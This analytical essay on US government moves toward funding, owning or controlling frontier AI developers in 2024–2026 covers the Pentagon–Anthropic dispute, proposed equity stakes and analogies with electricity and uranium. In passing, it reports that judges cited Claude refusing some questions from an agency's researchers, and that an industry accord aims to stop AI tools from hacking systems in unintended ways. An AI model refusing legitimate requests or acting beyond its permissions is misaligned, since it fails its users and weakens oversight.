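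Congress has ignored such limits in an emergency. In 1943 the US deficit was more than a quarter of national output, and the Federal Reserve held interest rates down so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96–0 for a pandemic relief act worth about $2.2 trillion, three times the cost of Berg and Ho's project. Congress also funded the Manhattan Project during the Second World War while most of its members didn't know it existed, though nobody could hide spending of $244 billion a year that way.

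Even a war or a visible failure isn't always enough to get money from Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the administration's request for $67 billion for its conflict with Iran was still pending in mid-November. The same month, technical problems grounded flights across the country, and the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that members of both parties were sceptical and wanted to know what had gone wrong before approving the money. Lawmakers would probably be at least as suspicious of AI companies that said they needed a trillion dollars.

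## Why the US government has sought a role in AI companies

US officials have shown much more interest in controlling or partly owning AI companies than in paying for their clusters. The table lists the main moves and proposals since late 2024, including one from OpenAI's chief executive. None of the people behind them publicly gave a shortage of private money as the reason.

| Date | Who | Move or proposal | Main reason given | Position in early December 2026 |
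|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | A programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI | Getting there before China | Congress hasn't created it |
| February 2026 | Defense Department | Make Anthropic supply its models under the Defense Production Act | Military use without the company's limits | The department didn't use the act |
| March 2026 | Defense Department | Exclude Anthropic from military supply chains | Risk that the model fails the armed forces | One order void, the other in force |
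| June 2026 | Commerce Department | Bar foreigners from Anthropic's two best models | National security | The department ended the order after 18 days |
| June 2026 | President Trump | Public shares in AI developers | A share of the gains for Americans | No deal |
| June 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | A 50% tax on top AI companies, paid in shares | A share of the gains for the public | Not law |
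| July 2026 | Sam Altman | A 5% stake from each leading developer | A share of the gains for the public | No deal |
| September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Outside audits and internal checks | Safety | Signed, but voluntary |
| October 2026 | Trump | A "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy | Keeping the American lead | Report due around February 2027 |
| November 2026 | Trump | A stake in Nvidia | A return like the one on Intel | Undecided |

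### A programme to beat China

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, came closest to proposing a government AGI project. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems that match or beat people across all kinds of thinking.

Under the proposal, private companies would still do the building, but the executive branch could use money from Congress to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give orders for AI equipment a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, so suppliers would have to fill them before other orders.

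The commission wanted public money to win a race, not to replace investors who had given up. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to decide to build first and fund the work afterwards. The commission can only advise, and the Genesis Mission is far too small to be the programme it wanted.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

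In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to act against Anthropic if it didn't supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. He said he could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. As Amodei pointed out at the time, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as essential to the armed forces and the second treats it as a danger to them.

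Hegseth never used the act. It is an open legal question whether the act could force a developer to drop its terms of use or retrain a model, rather than just fill government orders first.

Instead, he barred Anthropic's products under two laws on 3 March, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) A federal court in California struck down one of the orders in August, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

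The second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent. Steptoe reports that the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its public statements. The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but neither account involves money. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

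National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that agencies could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. That would let the government pressure a developer without buying shares in it. This is still mostly a customer's power. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and keep its contractors from using it in military work, but it can't decide what Anthropic trains or sells to everyone else.

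Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because at its May 2026 revenue rate it earned the contract's full value in under two days.

The export order in June was much harsher because it reached Anthropic's ordinary customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, which by Anthropic's account cited national security authorities. Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see the company as a national security threat. The Commerce Department ended the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government controlled who could use Anthropic's best models for 18 days and obtained changes to the product without owning any of the company or lending it money.

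### Shares for the public

In June 2026, Trump confirmed that his officials were considering taking shares in AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. The idea came from the industry. *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* (NOTUS) reports that Altman pitched it to Trump in early 2025, but that Anthropic hadn't yet discussed it.

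The proposed stakes vary widely. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, to give the public a "direct ownership stake" (quoted in Axios, *Trump*, 2026).

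A company gets no cash for shares it gives away. A developer worth $1 trillion would receive $50 billion if it sold the government a 5% stake, enough for another Colossus 2, but if it donated the stake it would still have to find the money for its next cluster. Both plans would move wealth from AI companies to the public, whereas under the cost argument public money would flow to the companies.

Sanders's tax would take half of existing shareholders' stakes. New investors would lose nothing, because they would pay half as much for each share. But if they suspected that the one-time tax might be repeated, they would demand a higher return for funding each later cluster, as they would if they feared seizure. The tax, which is meant to share the profits, could then help create a shortage of private money that has not occurred so far.

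The tax isn't law, and Trump could veto it even after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. He said in June that he and Sanders weren't far apart on some of the economics, but a voluntary gift of a few per cent of a company is very different from a tax that takes half.

A developer might give shares away as what Kalash calls "political insurance", because a small public stake may cost it less than harsh regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) adds that the government would have a financial reason to help the companies grow, since 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Altman first offered shares around the time OpenAI began asking for tax credits and loans, so he may have hoped for help in return, though there is no public evidence of such a trade.

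The offers have not yet led to an agreement. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told *TIME* he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but might take shares in them. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company.

### Intel, U.S. Steel and Nvidia

Trump's model is the government's deal with Intel, which comes closer to the cost argument than anything he has proposed for AI developers. In August 2025, the government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker, which was struggling and needed cash, and received 9.9% of its shares. The money came from support the government had already promised. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no seat on the board and left the company's managers in charge.

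The Intel investment has also been very profitable. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. Mint counts 43 deals for shares, or rights to acquire them, since Trump returned to office, at a total cost of around $30 billion. That is about 4% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend on building in 2026, and none of it has bought a share in a leading AI developer.

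The US government gained power over U.S. Steel without paying for it. When Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy the company in 2025, Trump made his approval depend on a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or cutting back certain plants. The companies didn't need government money, but they did need his permission for the deal. An AI developer may also need permission to export models, merge with a rival or connect a huge site to the grid, however rich it is.

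A month after Alphabet and Meta reported negative free cash flow, Trump was talking about a government stake in Nvidia, whose free cash flow was positive. "Maybe I should do it", he said, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need government aid. Trump himself worries that somebody might accuse the government of insider trading.

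Nvidia's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes the White House as instrumental in his return. If so, the government helped choose the head of the most important supplier in AI before it owned any shares.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The agreement Trump reached with the industry in September 2026 is much milder. The heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence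 Force’?*, signing was voluntary and the accord seems to have no legal force. Accounts of its terms mention no public funding.

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he has told agencies to use for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The group has no one from the Treasury or the Department of Energy, though a body preparing to build a giant cluster would probably include someone from one of them.

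Clayton worries about losing the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). His group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It could recommend public funding, though coordination and AI incident reporting are closer to its stated task.

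Trump has generally preferred to let AI companies police themselves. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS in November he doesn't mind guardrails as long as they don't put the United States behind China. That leaves room for more government control, but he was talking about rules, not running the laboratories.

### Has nationalization already begun?

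Belfield and Aschenbrenner both expect the government to take the lead while companies stay private and do much of the work. The US government's actions in 2026 look more like this arrangement than a takeover, though it hasn't organised anything resembling the joint projects they describe.

Altman has some sympathy for a bigger public role. In March 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict, he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this didn't seem very likely on the current path. He doesn't mention cost in the remarks that Futurism quotes. He has since kept looking for private investors and offered the public 5% of the company's shares, which doesn't suggest he plans to hand the company over to the government.

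Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives to expect nationalization if they take away office jobs and also refuse to work with the military. Palantir sells to the military, so he has an interest in that advice. But public anger could plausibly lead to a takeover even if the companies weren't short of money, and if anything, their wealth would make a takeover more tempting.

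Kalash thinks nationalization has already begun. He argues that it usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and the United States has used most of these. But his definition is too broad to settle whether the government will build AGI. Banks work under licences, public guarantees and officials who can overrule their managers, and few people would call them nationalized. He is right that ownership is a poor measure of power, since the export order affected Anthropic's business far more than a passive 5% stake would have.

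In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks both would lead officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would weaken competition. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

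The case against small stakes is strongest when the government owns part of one competitor and regulates them all. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a referee shouldn't have a stake in one of the teams. Kalash shares this worry and proposes a separate fund whose shares carry limited or no voting rights, while independent regulators keep their full powers over the companies. That might work in theory, but a president who publicly admires the government's profit on Intel would find it hard to ignore the share price when his regulators consider a case.

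Thierer's objections are about what the government should do, so they are little help in predicting what it will do. More than 40 deals in less than two years suggest that free-market arguments have had little effect on this administration.

### Electricity and uranium

Another objection to the idea of an inevitable takeover is that a technology can be essential to modern war without having a Manhattan Project. Electricity never had one, though tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on it. Steel, explosives and computers are similar. The armed forces buy these things from private suppliers and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Agencies could treat AI the same way by renting a general model and keeping their own data and tools secret.

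Governments have taken different roles in supplying electricity. Britain and France nationalized their power industries after the Second World War. In the United States, only about one farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, because private utilities thought that long lines to scattered farms wouldn't be profitable. The federal government responded in two ways. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, built dams and power lines and bought out the main private utility in Tennessee. The Rural Electrification Administration lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives whose members owned the lines.

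These cases partly support the cost argument because they show the US government stepping in where private investors wouldn't. But much the same gap led to public ownership in one programme and to loans in the other. The governments also weren't trying to protect a secret, so the electricity cases don't show what they would do with a technology they were afraid of losing.

The best reply to the electricity argument is that a model is much easier to steal than a power industry. A spy who copies the plans of a power station still has to build it, but one who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the result of the whole training run and needs only enough chips to use it. If adapting the model to military work is cheap, guarding only that final stage protects very little. Frontier training also happens at a small number of enormous sites, which a government can watch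 much more easily than every user of electricity.

In these respects AI looks more like uranium enrichment, the difficult step in making one kind of nuclear bomb. The US government owned its enrichment plants for about half a century, but it hired companies to run them. So even the comparison that best supports Aschenbrenner's argument involves a good deal of private management.

The case for the government imposing its own security on AI developers depends partly on how long a stolen model would stay ahead. If developers elsewhere can publish something nearly as good within months, a thief gains little and there is less reason for strict security. If the lead would last for years, the government has a strong reason to step in. It could require the security by law while the companies kept paying for their own clusters.

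### When a company can't refuse

The cost of training could still determine how much control the government gets. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms because it could do without the contract. A developer that relied on a federal guarantee to triple the size of its cluster would find it much harder to refuse the government's conditions, because it would lose two thirds of the cluster.

In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, General Motors ran short of cash and turned to the US government, which pushed out its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, took the company through bankruptcy and ended up with about 61% of the shares. Ford, which had borrowed about $23 billion in 2006, before credit became scarce, got through the crisis without a rescue and kept its managers and shareholders.

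Alphabet's position resembles Ford's. It has raised more than it needs while investors are willing to pay, and it can turn down a bad offer. OpenAI, which was still struggling to fill a funding round in December 2026, looks more like General Motors. But it doesn't support the hundreds of thousands of factory and supplier jobs that made ministers and presidents reluctant to let carmakers fail, so the US government would find it easier to refuse OpenAI any help.

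Security measures could also leave a developer short of money. An order that cuts off foreign customers, or a ban that drives away defence contractors, reduces the revenue that would have paid for the next cluster. The developer might then have to ask the government for help and accept terms it had once refused. The government would have acted first for security, but the shortage it helped cause would give it much more control.

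The terms of public funding need not amount to a government project. Kalash suggests that a state could ask for a share of revenue, rights to buy stock, guaranteed service for public agencies and a safe copy of essential model infrastructure in case the company fails. These terms would all leave the company's managers in charge of research. Public funding would become a government AGI project only if officials decided what the company trains and when. None of the US government's publicly known demands on AI companies in 2026 went that far.
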